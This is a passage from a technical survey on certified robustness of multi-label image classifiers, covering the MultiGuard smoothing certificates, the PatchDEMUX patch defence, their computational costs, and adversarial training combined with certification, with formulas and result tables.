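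The proof assumes that the guarantee fails, meaning that fewer than $e$ of the input's $d$ true labels remain among the $k$ predicted labels. Then at least $d-e+1$ true labels are missing, and at least $k-e+1$ of the predicted labels are false. Each of these false labels must have at least as many votes as each missing true label. If the vote limits make this impossible, the guarantee holds.

Applying the vote limit to each label separately gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. Suppose a picture has two true labels that each get 45% of the votes and two false labels that each get 5%. Each noisy copy gives one vote ($k'=1$), the smoothed classifier predicts two labels, and the budget equals $\sigma$. When each label is bounded separately, a true label could fall to 13% and a false label could rise to 26%, so neither true label can be certified.

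But the attacker has only one perturbation. The two true labels have 90% of the votes between them, and their combined share can't fall below 61%, so at least one of them keeps 30.5% or more. The two false labels together can't rise above 39%, which leaves the weaker one with at most 19.5%. They can't both overtake the stronger true label, so at least one true label survives. In general, if $u$ labels have a combined share $P$, the strongest of them keeps at least

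$$\frac{k'}{u}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{P}{k'}\Big) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The main test used 500 random VOC2007 test images and 1,000 noisy copies of each, with $\sigma = 0.5$. Each copy counted for one vote, and the classifier predicted three labels per image. The chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.1% per image. The table gives the certified scores for a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

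| Certificate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, one label at a time | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The joint terms account for the whole improvement. Precision looks low partly because the classifier always predicts three labels, so precision can't exceed 33% on a picture with one true label. A precision of 31.3% means that, on average, 0.94 true labels per picture are guaranteed to remain among the three. Joint certification also did better on COCO and NUS-WIDE, where the smoothed classifier predicted ten labels.

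The budget is small for these images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pictures are 448 pixels on each side, a Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each value by about a sixth of a brightness step. The noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 steps. More noise makes the certified scores fall more slowly as the budget grows, but it lowers the scores when there is no attack.

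The certificate also doesn't specify which labels survive. If a stalkerware author wants to hide call recording, a guarantee of "at least one label" is little help, because the surviving label could be GPS tracking. The theorem can certify any chosen set of labels, including a single one, but certifying a single label loses the advantage of pooling the true labels' votes.

### Stickers instead of faint noise

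*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies robustness against a different attacker, who can change the pixels in one small region in any way but can't change the rest. An attacker could do this in the real world with a printed sticker. The region can be anywhere in the image and covers about 2% of it in the main experiments.

PatchDEMUX treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and protects each with an existing single-label defence. The experiments use PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks. It has 36 masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides the patch wherever it is. For a question like "is there a dog?", it works as follows:

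1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave the minority answer and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the answers for one of these masks agree, return its answer.
3. If none of them passes this check, return the majority answer from the first round.

The certificate requires the classifier to predict correctly on the image under every pair of masks. The mask that hides the patch then gives the correct prediction, alone or combined with any second mask, whatever the patch contains. If the correct prediction is in the minority, this mask passes the second round. If it is in the majority, no mask with a wrong prediction can pass, because adding the mask that hides the patch always makes the prediction correct.

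Jacob and colleagues count the certified labels to get a lower bound on true positives and upper bounds on false positives and false negatives, then use these bounds to compute certified precision and recall. As in MultiGuard, treating labels separately overestimates what the attacker can do. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels has a certificate. The first two are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the third only to one near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one label is still predicted correctly, and certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0. The tighter procedure records the vulnerable locations for each label and counts the failures at the worst location.

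The table gives average precision with a vision transformer. The figures pool all labels and leave out recall below 25%, so they aren't comparable with the usual mAP.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | Defence, clean | Certified, labels separate | Certified, single patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| VOC2007 | 96.1% | 92.6% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

The certified figures are far below the clean ones, but real attacks might do much less damage. Many objects in COCO are small enough for a pair of masks to hide, and the certificate then fails even if no patch could fool the classifier. The single-patch figure is also pessimistic because it combines the worst location for missed labels with the worst location for false ones. The certified figure is 46.0% against an attacker who only tries to cause missed labels and 49.5% against one who only tries to add false labels.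 Jacob and colleagues ran no attacks, since their limits hold for any attack, so the gap between the certificate and the actual damage is unknown.

Larger patches quickly weaken the guarantee. On COCO, without the training described below, certified average precision was 51.2% for patches covering 0.5% of the image, 38.0% for 2% and 19.7% for 8%.

### What certificates cost

PatchDEMUX lowered clean average precision by about six points on COCO and three and a half on VOC2007. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lose similar amounts of accuracy, but the tasks, measures and attackers all differ.

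Smoothing and adversarial training can be compared more closely on CIFAR-10, where both have results for a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The 20 adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's survey average 91.8% clean accuracy and 76.4% under AutoAttack. The smoothed networks of Cohen and colleagues reached at most 43% certified accuracy at that budget, with 75% clean accuracy. These smoothed networks are older than most of those in the survey, and their 43% is a guarantee, while the 76.4% is only the accuracy measured under one set of attacks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

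Adversarial training makes training several times slower but doesn't slow down predictions. These certified defences add most of their extra computation to each prediction. PatchDEMUX raised the median time per COCO image from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds, even though it uses each masked image for all 80 labels instead of running the network separately for each label. Using 16 masks instead of 36 cuts the time to 1.9 seconds and lowers average precision by at most two points. MultiGuard runs the network on 1,000 noisy copies of each image.

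### Combining certificates with adversarial training

Smoothing works with any network, so an obvious idea is to smooth one that has had adversarial training. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found that this gives noticeably weaker certificates than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier itself. Their attack looks for the perturbation that most lowers the average probability of the correct class $y$ over $s$ noisy copies:

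$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} F_y(x + \delta + \eta_i)\Big).$$

Here $F_y$ is the network's probability for the correct class and $\eta_i$ is the noise. The network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The order of the logarithm and the average matters because averaging the logarithms instead gives an attack on the underlying network that also withstands noise. Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

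At a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.5, this training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra data. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56%, while clean accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. The guarantee comes entirely from the usual smoothing certificate, which is computed from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Adversarial training makes the network's predictions more consistent under noise, so the certificate covers a larger radius.

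Certified training can also make networks more resistant to ordinary attacks. It lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss at the perturbation an attack happens to find. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses it for this purpose and to reduce or prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. Clean accuracy fell as a result, and it fell more where training had lowered the bound further.

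For multi-label classifiers, the closest experiment is the fine-tuning in PatchDEMUX. For each COCO training image, a greedy algorithm picks a pair of masks that gives a high loss, and the classifier trains on the masked image. This is adversarial training with masks instead of small pixel changes. It raised certified average precision from 38.0% to 44.9%, and clean average precision with the defence from 83.8% to 85.3%. However, training on randomly placed masks came within about a point of the same certified result, so choosing high-loss masks added little to the gain from training on masked images.

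MultiGuard trains its underlying classifiers with random noise alone. Its theorem holds for any classifier, so networks trained using the method of Salman and colleagues could replace them without a new proof. With several labels, though, the training attack would have to lower the true labels' combined share of the votes, because the certificate depends on it.
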